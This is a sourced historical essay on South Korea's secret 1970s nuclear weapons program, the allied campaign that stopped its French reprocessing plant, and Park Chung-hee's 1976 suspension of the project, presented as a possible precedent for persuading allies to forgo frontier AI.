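# South Korea's abandoned nuclear weapons program of the 1970s and its use as a precedent for restraining allies in AI

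## Why South Korea wanted a bomb and what it began to build

In the early 1970s Park Chung-hee, the general who had ruled South Korea since the early 1960s, began a secret effort to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States had defended the country since the Korean War of 1950–53 and kept troops and nuclear weapons there, but Park had come to doubt that this protection would last. American officials worked out what he was doing in late 1974. The United States, with help from Canada and eventually France, then stopped South Korea from buying a French plant that could have supplied plutonium, and in December 1976 Park suspended the weapons project. South Korea still has no nuclear weapons. The episode is a possible precedent for a leading state trying to persuade its allies to forgo frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in return for protection and access.

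### From reactor fuel to a warhead

A state can make a bomb from highly enriched uranium or from plutonium, and South Korea pursued plutonium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a running reactor. The used fuel is highly radioactive and only a small part of it is plutonium, so a separate plant has to dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. The extracted plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or into bombs, so a government can buy a reprocessing plant and plausibly claim that it only wants electricity. A weapons program also needs a warhead, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, and an aircraft or missile to carry it.

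Plutonium suits bombs best when the fuel has spent only a short time in the reactor, so the type of reactor matters a good deal. South Korea's first power reactors were American and ran on imported enriched uranium. *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975), a joint US intelligence study that the CIA released only in 2024, pointed out that frequent fuel changes would use up imported fuel at a rate that suppliers and inspectors would quickly notice. Seoul was also buying a Canadian CANDU reactor, which uses natural uranium and can be refueled without shutting down. The study considered the CANDU easier to adapt to making weapons-grade plutonium, and considered diversion from it somewhat harder to detect.

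The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards already covered South Korea's American reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 goes further by requiring member states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards and not to acquire such weapons. *The Failed Plan* (Kwanghoon Han, 2023) describes the treaty as codifying a division between the five signatories that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and everyone else. South Korea signed early but did not ratify until April 1975, so the treaty did not bind it during the program's first years.

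A government can also acquire the skills and facilities to build a capability quickly but stop before building it, which is called latency. American officials once called this "nuclear pregnancy", according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified American documents.

### Why Park doubted the United States

A security guarantee is a stronger state's promise to defend an ally, and it is believable only as far as troops, plans and public commitments back it up. The nuclear umbrella is the part of the guarantee that promises nuclear retaliation on the ally's behalf. The ally fears abandonment, meaning that its protector will leave, or will stay but fail to fight when needed. Nothing removes that fear completely, because the protector still decides whether to fight.

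South Korea had more visible nuclear protection than most allies. The United States had kept tactical nuclear weapons there since 1958. But according to Yong-Sup Han's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2018), Washington had sent them without notifying the South Korean president at the time, and it would not tell Seoul how many there were or where. *The Evolution of U.S. Extended Deterrence and South Korea's Nuclear Ambitions* (Jang, 2016) argues that Park's uncertainty grew during the 1960s despite these weapons and led to the decision to seek a South Korean bomb.

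The events of January 1968 did much to weaken South Korea's confidence in American protection. North Korean commandos attacked the Blue House, the presidential office in Seoul, and two days later North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*. The Johnson administration urged Park to show restraint over the raid and opened secret talks with the North over the ship, which took most of a year to free the crew. When North Korea attacked an American spy plane in international airspace in 1969, President Nixon prepared for massive retaliation, including nuclear strikes, but took no military action. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) describes the United States as beginning to look "weak-kneed."

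In 1969 Nixon announced the Nixon Doctrine, under which Asian allies were to take on more of their own defense. In early 1970 Washington decided, over Park's strong objections, to withdraw an army division from Korea, and the 7th Infantry Division left in 1971. Burr gives the cut as 20,000 troops out of 63,000. Some sources, such as the encyclopedia article *South Korea and weapons of mass destruction*, give 26,000 without explaining the difference. The lower number is safer because it is the size of the reduction Washington decided on, but either way the Americans removed roughly a third to two-fifths of their force in one step. South Korean soldiers were fighting beside Americans in Vietnam at the time, which had given Seoul some leverage, but it lost that leverage as the United States pulled out of the war.

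In 1971 Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger began dealing directly with China, whose army had fought South Korea two decades earlier, without first consulting Seoul. Park wondered whether they would next talk to North Korea behind his back. His doubts about American priorities were justified. In about April 1973 an interdepartmental group in Washington wrote that "our basic interests in the Korean peninsula are strategic", according to the notes to *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (2011), the journal version of Hayes and Moon's essay. That February, Kissinger had told the South Korean foreign minister that South Korea basically needed to build up its own forces and rely on itself.

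Hayes and Moon rank the opening to China as the most important of these blows, while Jang, in later work that Burr cites, calls the troop withdrawal a major catalyst. The chronology fits best with doubts that built up slowly through the 1960s, since cabinet-level talk of a nuclear program began in 1969, before the withdrawal decision and well before the opening to China. *Regional Rivalries and Nuclear Responses* (Jack, Agmon and colleagues, 1978), a study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, also named lowered confidence in outside guarantees as probably the chief reason for countries in the region to move toward nuclear weapons. But it was written after a further American withdrawal announcement, so it is better evidence about 1977 than about 1972.

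North Korea alone gave the South reason to be afraid. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, cites estimates from the period that put the North's military strength at three times the South's. In 1974 a pro-North assassin killed Park's wife, and South Korea began to find infiltration tunnels under the border. Hayes and Moon nonetheless argue that Park wanted nuclear weapons mostly for political and symbolic reasons. They reason that, as a military man, he must have seen that a small arsenal would expose the South to Soviet attack without giving it an advantage over the North. He may have seen this, but they are inferring it from what a soldier ought to have known, and none of Park's papers confirm it.

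### A start with several dates

Published dates for the start of the program vary by about five years, mainly because writers are dating different events. Discussions in cabinet circles in 1969 produced no commitments. In 1972 Park told Oh Won-chul, a presidential secretary in charge of economic affairs, to look into nuclear weapons technology, and on 8 September he approved Oh's report. Its title referred to nuclear fuel, but according to Yong-Sup Han, it covered the types of nuclear weapon, the number South Korea would need, the production of weapons-grade plutonium, and how to obtain and purify fissile material. The plan was first to buy CANDU power reactors and a research reactor from Canada, then to buy reprocessing technology from France.

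Also in 1972, one physicist, helped by an explosives technician, began designing a weapon at the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), the defense ministry's research arm. Park ordered the missile program on 14 May 1974 and authorized a proper warhead design effort that December. CIA analysts used the December date in a June 1978 report, which the agency declassified in 2005 and Hayes and Moon quote at length. The Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History* dates the start of Project 890, the secret work at the ADD, to 1972, while an article in the CIA's journal puts the decision in the mid-1970s. Either date can be justified, depending on whether the program began with the presidential order to find material for a bomb in 1972 or with a staff designing one at the end of 1974.

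Korean documents would settle more of this, but there are hardly any. Oh has said that Park kept the confidential papers on Project 890 in his personal safe, and that they went to Chun Doo-hwan's new military government after Park's assassination in 1979. When Oh looked for them in the National Archives years later, they were not there. He suspects that Chun gave them to the Americans, but nobody has proved it. According to the Wilson Center account, many papers of the ADD and of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), the civilian nuclear laboratory, also seem to have been lost through poor storage. South Korea's diplomatic records are in better order, but they cover purchases from foreign suppliers, not the military work.

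Historians have therefore relied on interviews, often given decades later, and on American intelligence, which do not always agree. Oh is the most outspoken of the Korean witnesses and the main source for the 1972 plan. The CIA's 1978 report places him among officials who turned against the weapons program in late 1975 because it endangered the alliance. Yet Hayes and Moon note that other accounts describe Park, Oh and the head of the ADD as an "invincible triad" that protected the program from everyone else. The two versions are unlikely both to be right about the same months, and the papers from the safe are the ones that might settle the question.

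### Inside Project 890

By 1975 the ADD's executive vice president was running separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. The agency had recruited South Korean scientists from abroad. About fifty scientists and technicians worked on the nuclear warhead, in subgroups for the warhead itself, high explosives and computer codes. They made almost no progress, judging by the CIA's description, which Hayes and Moon reproduce. The CIA blamed "internal squabbling and technical incompetence".

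The missile team was five times as large, with more than 250 people by mid-1976, and it did much better. It started from the Nike-Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile that South Korea already had and that could also hit ground targets. An unmodified one could reach Pyongyang if fired from just behind the border. The ADD wanted a range of about 350 km, enough to cover industrial cities farther north and Sinuiju, the entry point for supplies from China. By May 1976 its engineers had nearly finished an initial design that kept only the original's control surfaces and part of its hydraulics.

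When Washington objected to the sale of a Lockheed propellant plant from California, the ADD bought the manufacturing know-how from a French company, and by mid-1976 it had cast and test-fired a reduced-scale rocket motor. It did not ask for American tracking radar technology, because the request might have exposed the program, and chose instead to improve the missile's onboard guidance. Under American pressure, the ADD accepted limits of 180 km on range and 440 kg on warhead weight. It had not yet built a prototype when Park suspended the project. The missile that eventually came of this work entered service in 1978 with a range of 180 km, according to CSIS's *NHK-1*.

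Above all, the project lacked anyone in charge. Park made the decision in late 1974 alone, after a briefing with few specifics, and would not delegate oversight within the Blue House. As of 1978, nobody had written a study of the costs and benefits of developing, deploying or using nuclear weapons. Nor had the government addressed who would hold the weapons and who could order their use. CIA analysts called the research agencies "unguided rockets". Within the ADD, a group at Taejon (now Daejeon) said it could build long-range missiles, but a group in Seoul did not believe it. The agency also deliberately exaggerated its abilities to get a bigger budget.

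Park may have wanted only latency, meaning the capacity to build a bomb later if he chose. According to a November 1974 report to Kissinger, which Burr published, Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. But the CIA later concluded that he had decided in 1974 only to acquire the capacity, as a "precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk". Some Blue House staff reasoned that Washington would in time tolerate a Korean nuclear program, because American military aid kept flowing to Israel despite suspicions that it had one. Latency fits the size of the effort better than a 1977 deadline does, because a serious attempt to build a bomb in three years would have put more than fifty people on the warhead and settled their disputes.

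### How near the project came

South Korea was not close to having a bomb when the program was suspended. It had no separated plutonium, no plant to separate any, and no reactor well suited to making weapons-grade material outside safeguards. Its two existing research reactors were no use for that purpose. It had sought a research reactor from Canada like the one that produced the plutonium for India's nuclear test of May 1974, but Canada broke off the talks. As late as March 1975, officials of the US National Security Council (1975) placed the program in its initial stages.

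American forecasts from these months differed on how soon South Korea could have nuclear weapons. The November 1974 report gave 1980 as the date. In the CIA's joint study, finished two months later, analysts doubted in a partly redacted sentence that a device was possible in less than ten years. Much of the difference probably comes from the route to a bomb that each forecast considered. The November report assumed that South Korea would violate safeguards on fuel from its declared reactors. The sentence in the CIA study follows a discussion of a home-built reactor free of safeguards, and the study's illustrative timetable had a Korean copy of the CANDU ready only in mid-1987. The State Department then told its embassy in Seoul that South Korea could have weapons and missiles "within" ten years, so what the analysts had considered a likely minimum now read more like a maximum.

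The 1975 study identified technology as the most serious constraint. KAERI had 217 professional staff in March 1974, and only eight of them held doctorates in physics or nuclear engineering. South Korea could afford a small program, yielding one or two weapons a year, which the study estimated would cost about $200 million over a decade before a first test. The defense budget for 1975 alone was roughly $1 billion. Delivery by aircraft posed little difficulty, since the country's two squadrons of F-4D fighter-bombers could already have carried a weapon to any target in the North. Park also wanted a missile in about five years, but the analysts thought ten more realistic.

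The warhead would have taken years too. In 1978, CIA analysts considered the explosive system that compresses the plutonium the hardest part of the design. Seoul had bought some of the instruments for testing such a system, but the analysts had no specific information on a Korean warhead and could only infer from the missile that it would be a simple device with a yield of a few to twenty kilotons. Design work could continue quietly at home for as long as the government funded it, but obtaining plutonium required equipment from abroad, and by 1974 Seoul was negotiating with France for the plant to extract it.

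## How the French reprocessing plant was stopped, 1974 to January 1976

Before turning to France, South Korea approached two American companies, Skelly Oil and Nuclear Fuel Services, and Mitsubishi of Japan about reprocessing technology in January 1972, but American opposition discouraged the attempt. In May, South Korea's science minister approached the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), the state body in charge of France's nuclear exports. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024), a study based largely on South Korean and American diplomatic files, describes France as an ideal partner because it had built its own bomb and stayed outside the NPT.

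In October 1974 the two sides exchanged a memorandum in Paris under which the CEA would supply technology and facilities for making and reprocessing reactor fuel. The memorandum did not legally bind France, though Seoul treated it as equivalent to a treaty. On 12 April 1975 KAERI signed a contract for a small reprocessing plant with Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN), a French engineering company. SGN still needed the French government's approval to build the plant.

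### Canada's reactors and the NPT

Seoul hoped to get much of the used fuel for the French plant from Canadian reactors. In August 1973 Canada offered a package of a CANDU reactor and an NRX, a research reactor that gives its operator more control over the plutonium in the fuel. The agreement was nearly ready to sign when India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian reactor. *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime* (Jang, 2017) traces what followed through Korean and Canadian archives. In June Canada demanded stricter control over reprocessed material and let Seoul know that a loan of about 570 million Canadian dollars was at stake. In December the Canadian cabinet decided to sell the CANDU only if South Korea ratified the NPT, and the Canadian ambassador delivered this ultimatum on 20 January 1975.

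Three days later a meeting of senior Korean officials recommended accepting it. Park agreed on 7 March, and the National Assembly, which he controlled, ratified the treaty on 19 March without substantial debate. Seoul deposited the ratification in Washington on 23 April, which is why many histories date it to April. The officials had hoped to get the NRX in return, but Canada promised only to discuss it and never sold it. Choi and Lee write that Canada dropped the NRX at Washington's request. Jang finds no clear sign of strong American pressure and attributes the change to the Indian test.

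The dates do not support the many accounts that also credit the United States with the ratification. The State Department did not instruct its embassy to press for ratification until 4 March, when the Korean prime minister had already approved it. Some historians cite a congressional resolution against an American reactor loan, but a senator introduced it only on the day Park made his decision, and Congress had not passed it. Jang is convincing on this point. Park also gave up little at the time by ratifying. He did it to get a reactor that would have helped a weapons program, and KAERI signed the French contract less than a month later.

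### What Washington knew and why it waited

In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defense planners wanted nuclear weapons. It had little evidence until November, when a French diplomat told Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. By 2 December the embassy saw a "strong presumption" that Seoul had decided to begin a weapons program. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) credits a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, with discovering the program. But his remark that "something is clearly afoot" dates from early 1975, so he probably confirmed and added detail to a suspicion the embassy already had.

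Washington waited another eight months before asking Seoul to give up the plant. Ambassador Richard Sneider had advised against "pussy-footing", but the State Department decided to secure its legal rights over used American fuel before objecting to the plant, as Burr recounts. It also wanted to sound out Canada and France first.

Kissinger, by now secretary of state, then hesitated. In July 1975 Lodal and Elliott, two members of the National Security Council staff, warned him in a memorandum, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, that Park would still have his reasons for wanting a bomb if the plant fell through. Seoul could then try another supplier or build a plant of its own. State Department officials suspected that Kissinger did not want to put too much pressure on an already uncertain ally. In August Habib, Vest and Lord argued in a State Department memorandum with the same title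 that the plant itself endangered the alliance, because the administration would struggle to maintain support at home for defending a country that seemed to be building a bomb.

Kissinger approved the approach, and later that month Sneider asked the science minister, Choi Hyung-sup, to cancel the plant. Choi "expressed surprise" and described the plant as a "learning tool". KAERI officials insisted that it was for training and that they would accept nothing less than the laboratory they had bought. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, formally refused, telling Sneider that cancelling would destroy Seoul's credibility with France.

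### Three bombs a year, under inspection

In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, argued that the plant was too small to produce material for weapons. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, replied that it could separate 20 kg of plutonium in a year if it ran without interruption. A bomb of the kind dropped on Nagasaki needed roughly 6 kg, so a year's output would have been enough for three bombs, and Seoul would have had enough for the first in under four months. Both estimates assume continuous operation, which was unlikely for a new plant and would have required a steady supply of used fuel. Hahm admitted that the point was "devastating" and that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted. His government nonetheless refused again on 23 October.

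The IAEA's Board of Governors had approved an agreement with France and South Korea in September that placed the plant under safeguards, and Seoul offered to let in American inspectors as well. Washington still objected, because inspectors could report the misuse of plutonium but could not confiscate it. A government with a working plant could store plutonium legally, then renounce its agreements and have most of what it needed for a bomb. Habib and colleagues concluded that only a complete ban on reprocessing and storing plutonium in South Korea was likely to protect against this. They also expected South Korea's neighbors to assume that it had a bomb, or could soon get one, whatever the inspectors found.

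American officials considered accepting the plant under extra controls, such as permanent American access and a rule that Korea would get its plutonium back only as finished fuel rods. *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord 1975) set out the objections. The United States would have been vouching for a program it distrusted, and it had already tried something similar at Israel's Dimona reactor, where Israeli restrictions weakened the inspections until Washington stopped inspecting. Seoul could also have demanded that American troops stay indefinitely in return for its restraint.

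The State Department's science bureau disagreed with the other bureaus. It thought Park might want only the option of building a bomb later, and it doubted how far Washington could legitimately press an NPT member to abandon a small plant that was consistent with peaceful purposes. This was a serious legal point, since the treaty promises its members access to civil nuclear technology. But the other bureaus had the better practical argument, because Park would need the plant as much to keep that option as to build a bomb at once.

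### "Even Japan"

Seoul's strongest objection was that Washington was allowing Japan to do what it forbade Korea. Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant, also from France, and had not yet ratified the NPT, as South Korea had by then. Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

Officials in Washington answered that Japan had made its plans years earlier, when studies of reprocessing were more optimistic, and that it had a much bigger nuclear industry. Sneider added that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, and that Washington had to consider how China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would react to a Korean plant. The Korea Times (2008) reported that, according to South Korean files released that year, he also told Seoul in September that Japan opposed the plant. If so, he made that claim before the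 State Department briefed a Japanese diplomat later that autumn. The diplomat seemed taken aback and said that a Korean bomb would be a serious problem for Japan.

The strategic answer was reasonable, but by giving it Washington conceded that it was applying a different standard to Korea. Washington also left out its main reason, American intelligence about the weapons program. Sneider did not disclose those suspicions when he made his request in August, according to *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing* (Lord and Miller, 1975). Koreans therefore heard mostly about costs and regional stability, which made it unnecessarily hard for Washington to answer the comparison with Japan.

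### What the United States and Canada could withhold

The largest source of American leverage was the financing for Kori II, South Korea's second American power reactor. The US Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, was to provide $249 million, made up of a $132 million loan and $117 million in credits and guarantees. In June 1975 Thomas Rees, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, wrote to the bank that Congress would probably find the financing "most inadvisable" unless Korea promised not to acquire a reprocessing plant under its exclusive control. Sneider could therefore present the threat to the loan in August as coming from Congress. By December the administration was ready to say that it would itself withdraw the financing request. By keeping the plant, Seoul risked losing reactor financing worth about sixty times the roughly $4 million SGN had spent on it.

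Washington also sought control over the plant's fuel. It claimed that its nuclear cooperation agreement with Seoul gave it a veto over reprocessing any used fuel from American reactors, and in July Seoul accepted this. Choi and Lee treat the veto as a plain term of the 1956 agreement, but Lodal and Elliott privately called Washington's reading "our tortured interpretation". Canada negotiated a similar veto over fuel from its own reactors. With both vetoes in force, the French plant would have had very little fuel that it could lawfully process. But Seoul might buy reactors elsewhere, and in the autumn of 1975 French and Korean officials were discussing the sale of two.

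Canada also held back the CANDU reactor by delaying its nuclear cooperation agreement with Seoul through 1975. It signed on 26 January 1976, once the French contract had been cancelled. Sneider urged Nam Duck-woo, the deputy prime minister, to correct any colleagues who believed that Canada was acting under American pressure. Sneider's position was defensible, since Canada had its own reasons to hold back after the Indian nuclear test. But on 4 December Washington asked Ottawa to make a parallel demand and to consider using reactor sales or credits as leverage.

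The United States also offered inducements. It would support a reprocessing plant shared by several Asian countries, if they came to need one, and help Korea with training and with making ordinary reactor fuel. The shared plant was a weak offer. American officials wanted it outside Korea and chose not to tell Seoul this at first, and a Korean official reported that Japan's interest had "cooled". Help with ordinary fuel was more useful because it served the civil program that Seoul said it cared about.

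### Strengthened opposition

After the October refusal, the State Department drew up four options. It could accept the plant with extra controls, ask for a moratorium of a few years, press harder with Canadian and French help, or press harder and also ask France to cancel. Sneider wanted a moratorium of two or three years and an acknowledgment that Korea might want a nuclear option later. His superiors thought this would condone the weapons plan and expose Washington to blackmail whenever it considered withdrawing troops. Habib and Lord saw "an element of bluff" in the Korean position and believed Park expected the Americans to back down.

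On 2 December, while in China with President Ford, Kissinger chose "strengthened opposition". Sneider was to go to the prime minister and, if that failed, to Park. The plan ruled out breaking existing contracts, cutting off private nuclear trade or threatening the security relationship, although its talking points warned that the plant could seriously affect "our political and security relationships". Kissinger put off a decision on the moratorium until he knew how Seoul responded.

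A vice minister in Seoul soon asked for details of the help the United States would give. Washington thought Seoul might be reconsidering, or might be stalling and seeking more in return. The State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a cable of 19 December, told Sneider to see Park as soon as possible unless Seoul agreed to cancel the plant, and to avoid technical discussions with lower-level officials. Washington was willing to give Park something to save face, but before specifying any benefits it wanted his assurance that he would abandon the plant.

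In January 1976 South Korea cancelled the contract. American and Korean officials met in February and June to discuss further nuclear assistance, but they held no talks on revising the cooperation agreement.

### What France wanted

France had little commercial reason to fight for the plant. In 1975 Bertrand Goldschmidt, its representative on the IAEA's board, told the Americans that there "wasn't much money in reprocessing sales" and that France would accept a Korean cancellation if Saint-Gobain recovered its costs. Covering even $4 million in costs was awkward for Washington. Lodal and Elliott feared that Congress would see a direct payment as "buying them off", and Seoul was already unhappy about cuts in military aid. Habib and his colleagues expected the Koreans to absorb the cost for the sake of their reactors.

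France could accept a cancellation more easily than it could order one. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted better relations with Washington, but the CEA and his prime minister, Jacques Chirac, held the Gaullist view that France should sell nuclear technology independently and use the income to strengthen its own program. If Giscard had cancelled an international contract on American instructions, the Gaullists in his own government would have revolted. According to Choi and Lee, he asked Ford to make Seoul withdraw and put off approving the construction work in the meantime. SGN, meanwhile, was drawing up a list of technicians for the job.

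Giscard also wanted American help with France's nuclear forces. Ford approved additional assistance with ballistic missiles in June 1975, but it still needed clearance from Congress. France repeated its request in October, and in November it asked about a powerful American computer and technical advice on improving its missiles. Choi and Lee argue that this bargaining persuaded Giscard to accept the American position on Korea. The two negotiations overlapped, and Giscard had good reason to cooperate if he wanted missile technology, but Choi and Lee's evidence that he traded cooperation on Korea for missile help is mostly the timing.

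France was also taking part in the London talks that produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, agreed on common rules. Canada wanted buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. France wanted safeguards only on the items sold, and it and West Germany refused an outright ban on reprocessing exports. By the end of 1975 the exporters had agreed to "restraint", a term vague enough that France could apply it differently to different customers. In March 1976 the French foreign minister defended the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan as consistent with the London principles, according to the summary of the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). That December France promised fuel to everyone who bought its reactors, so that they would not need reprocessing plants,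 but the Pakistani contract apparently still stood, according to The Press' *French nuclear decision* (1976).

### Why Seoul cancelled

Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave up when it realized that France would not deliver. Their best evidence is a meeting in Japan on 10–12 December 1975, where SGN told KAERI's deputy head that the French president was withholding approval because he doubted that Korea's purposes were peaceful. Seoul offered assurances, but Paris kept delaying. By their account, Seoul worked with the CEA to get as much as it could from the Americans before giving up the contract, rather than simply giving in to Washington.

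The American records emphasize pressure from Washington more. On 10 December, as the meeting in Japan began, Sneider warned the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications" if the purchase went ahead, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. According to the CIA's 1978 report, as reproduced by Hayes and Moon, Park ended the French talks to avoid friction with the United States. Hayes and Moon also write that the United States threatened to break the alliance, though they place this mainly after 1975.

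These explanations are hard to separate, because France was holding back partly at Washington's request. In early December American diplomats told the French ambassador they had firmly concluded that Seoul had a secret weapons program. They stressed the importance of France not starting work on the contract, but did not ask it to cancel. On 19 December the State Department still understood France to be "seriously considering" what it had heard, so France was probably not yet close to a final refusal when the pressure on Seoul peaked.

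The Pakistani sale is also hard to reconcile with Choi and Lee's emphasis. Kissinger objected to that plant too, but France defended the sale, even though it had the same president, the same London rules and the same interest in American missiles. Pakistan did not depend on American troops, and Washington had far less to withhold from it. American pressure on South Korea therefore probably mattered more than any French change of mind. The French delay still helped a good deal, because France was the only supplier that could have made the American and Canadian threats bearable for Seoul.

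Kissinger and Canada's foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, agreed that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. This was premature, because although Seoul had lost its planned source of plutonium, Park still doubted the American guarantee and did not suspend Project 890 for another eleven months.

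## Security guarantees, the end of Project 890 and whether the restraint lasted

Months before South Korea gave up the French plant, Park said publicly what would make him build a bomb. In an interview published in the *Washington Post* on 12 June 1975, he said that if the United States withdrew its nuclear umbrella, "we would have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves". He said South Korea already had the capability but was not developing it. Both claims were false, because the country had no way to separate plutonium and Park had authorized a warhead design effort six months earlier.

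### A plan or a bargaining move

Choi (2013), in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76*, treats the interview as partly a bluff. Saigon had fallen to North Vietnam in April 1975, and Park wanted a promise that American troops would stay in Korea. Choi argues that Park had little to lose by offering to give up a slow, weak program in exchange. This fits Park's conduct after June 1975 better than his conduct before it, because Seoul had spent three years trying to keep its weapons work secret, and it could not bargain with a program the Americans didn't know about. Park more likely began the program as insurance and started bargaining with it once the Americans had found out, which is roughly Choi's account too.

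The interview had mixed results. On 24 June Ambassador Sneider told Washington that uncertainty about the American presence was leading Park to plan for nuclear weapons. He called American policy "ill-defined" and proposed a lasting partnership, with a significant American force staying in Korea indefinitely. But Ingersoll, at the State Department, took the interview as confirmation that Seoul intended to build a bomb, which strengthened the case for stopping the plant. President Ford also could not promise an indefinite presence, because he faced an election and a public tired of Asian wars. When a reporter asked on 25 June whether he would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea, he would neither confirm nor deny it.

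### What Washington promised

In August Ford sent his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, to Seoul. According to the Wilson Center's *Memoranda of Conversations between James R. Schlesinger and Park Chung Hee* (1975), Schlesinger foresaw no basic change in American troop levels for five years. He promised to rotate F-111 bombers through South Korea, where China and the Soviet Union would notice them, and offered to help the Korean arms industry. He expected Ford to win re-election, but thought even the Democrats were unlikely to end American support. Choi describes the troop assurance as lasting only until 1977, but in the memorandum Schlesinger gives 1977 as the year he expected Congress to try again to cut forces overseas.

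Park asked for U.S. troops to stay until he completed a five-year rearmament plan, and for a substantial force to remain after that. He also explained his interview, saying he had told the journalist that he did not expect the United States to remove its nuclear umbrella, and that he thought saying nothing would have hurt Korean morale.

According to Choi, Schlesinger also warned Park that breaking the NPT would destroy the alliance. The released parts of the memorandum do not support this. In them, Schlesinger says more mildly that Washington attached "extreme importance" to the treaty and that Korean membership had avoided a serious political problem in the United States. But censors removed much of the nuclear discussion, and he may have made the threat in the passages they cut.

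American commanders in Korea gave Park a more practical assurance. In 1975 Generals Richard Stilwell and James Hollingsworth revised the war plan so that allied forces would answer an invasion with a quick offensive into the North. Hayes and Moon write that the new plan impressed Park and that he asked Schlesinger to leave both generals in Korea for another year. None of these assurances persuaded him to give up the plant. Less than two weeks after Schlesinger's visit, Park's government refused to cancel it, and it refused again in October.

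### Warnings about the alliance

The United States hardened its language in December 1975. In a cable, the State Department asked whether Korea was prepared to risk not only the American offer of nuclear help but also "mutuality of interest". According to Choi, Philip Habib, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia and a former ambassador in Seoul, met Park in secret on 9 December. Choi had no record of the conversation but infers that Habib threatened sanctions. The prime minister, Kim Jong-pil, later said that Park had recognized the risk to relations with the United States.

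In May 1976 Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger, warned that Washington would review its support for South Korea unless Park abandoned reprocessing. Choi takes this from an interview that a Korean magazine published in 1995, so the exact wording is uncertain. Han writes that Kissinger threatened to terminate the alliance. The plan that Kissinger approved in December 1975 had ruled out threatening the security relationship, so such a threat would have gone beyond his own policy. The evidence better supports a threat to review the relationship than a threat to end it, though the difference may have been small to a government that feared abandonment.

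Rumsfeld's warning is puzzling if Seoul had already cancelled the plant in January. Choi argues that Seoul only began a review in January and formally cancelled the plant some time before mid-September, when Sneider discussed the cancellation at the White House. But that meeting establishes only the latest possible date. Choi and Lee's later study dates the cancellation to January, and Canada's decision to sign its reactor agreement that month supports this date. Rumsfeld may have wanted to make sure Park did not look for another plant, since Project 890 was still running.

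### The killings at Panmunjom

On 18 August 1976 American and South Korean soldiers went to trim a poplar tree in the Joint Security Area at Panmunjom, inside the demilitarized zone. North Korean soldiers attacked them and killed two American officers, Arthur Bonifas and Mark Barrett. Park demanded retaliation. He reminded Sneider and Stilwell that the United States had not punished North Korea in 1968 and 1969, and said that Pyongyang now considered the Americans a "paper tiger".

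Three days later American engineers cut the tree down, guarded by a platoon with pistols and 64 South Korean special forces soldiers. Without Stilwell's knowledge, the South Koreans had hidden rifles and grenades under their vehicles. Warships waited off the coast, B-52 bombers flew practice runs that North Korean radar could detect, and Stilwell had permission to fire on North Korean barracks if the soldiers there interfered. About 150 North Korean soldiers watched and did nothing. That afternoon Kim Il-sung sent a message calling the incident "regrettable". Kissinger said he had never seen the North Koreans so scared.

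The operation was small, but the United States had at last answered a North Korean attack with a display of force, which it had failed to do after the Blue House raid. Choi thinks the success helped Korea's leaders give up the nuclear program. Hayes and Moon also believe it influenced Park, and stress that its forces were conventional. This matters for the guarantee because the soldiers and aircraft that reassured Park were ones Washington could plausibly use without starting a nuclear war.

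### The suspension of December 1976

Park suspended Project 890 in December, stopping work on the missile as well as the warhead. Ryu Byong-hyon, then director of the South Korean Joint Chiefs of Staff, later recalled a clear order from Park to stop developing nuclear weapons. Park told his secretary Oh Won-chul to reorganize nuclear research, and Oh began sending projects to the cabinet for review.

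The same month, the government created the Korean Nuclear Fuel Development Institute, which took over KAERI's work on reprocessing. Officially, the institute was to concentrate on making fuel and testing used rods, but Han reports suspicions that it was also studying reprocessing and enrichment. In 1977, at American insistence, Seoul ordered the institute not to reprocess any fuel. Park had stopped the weapons work but kept many of the people needed to restart it.

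### Why he stopped

Hayes and Moon give most of the credit to American demonstrations of commitment in 1975 and 1976. The timing fits this explanation poorly. Schlesinger's assurances came just before two Korean refusals, and the operation at Panmunjom came seven months after Seoul cancelled the plant, so it could have affected only the suspension. The suspension is also hard to explain this way. Jimmy Carter won the presidency in November 1976 after promising to withdraw troops from South Korea, and Park suspended the project a month later. If Park had been relying on the guarantee alone, he would have had good reason to wait. He may have wanted to avoid giving Carter another argument for withdrawing, but no Korean document shows this.

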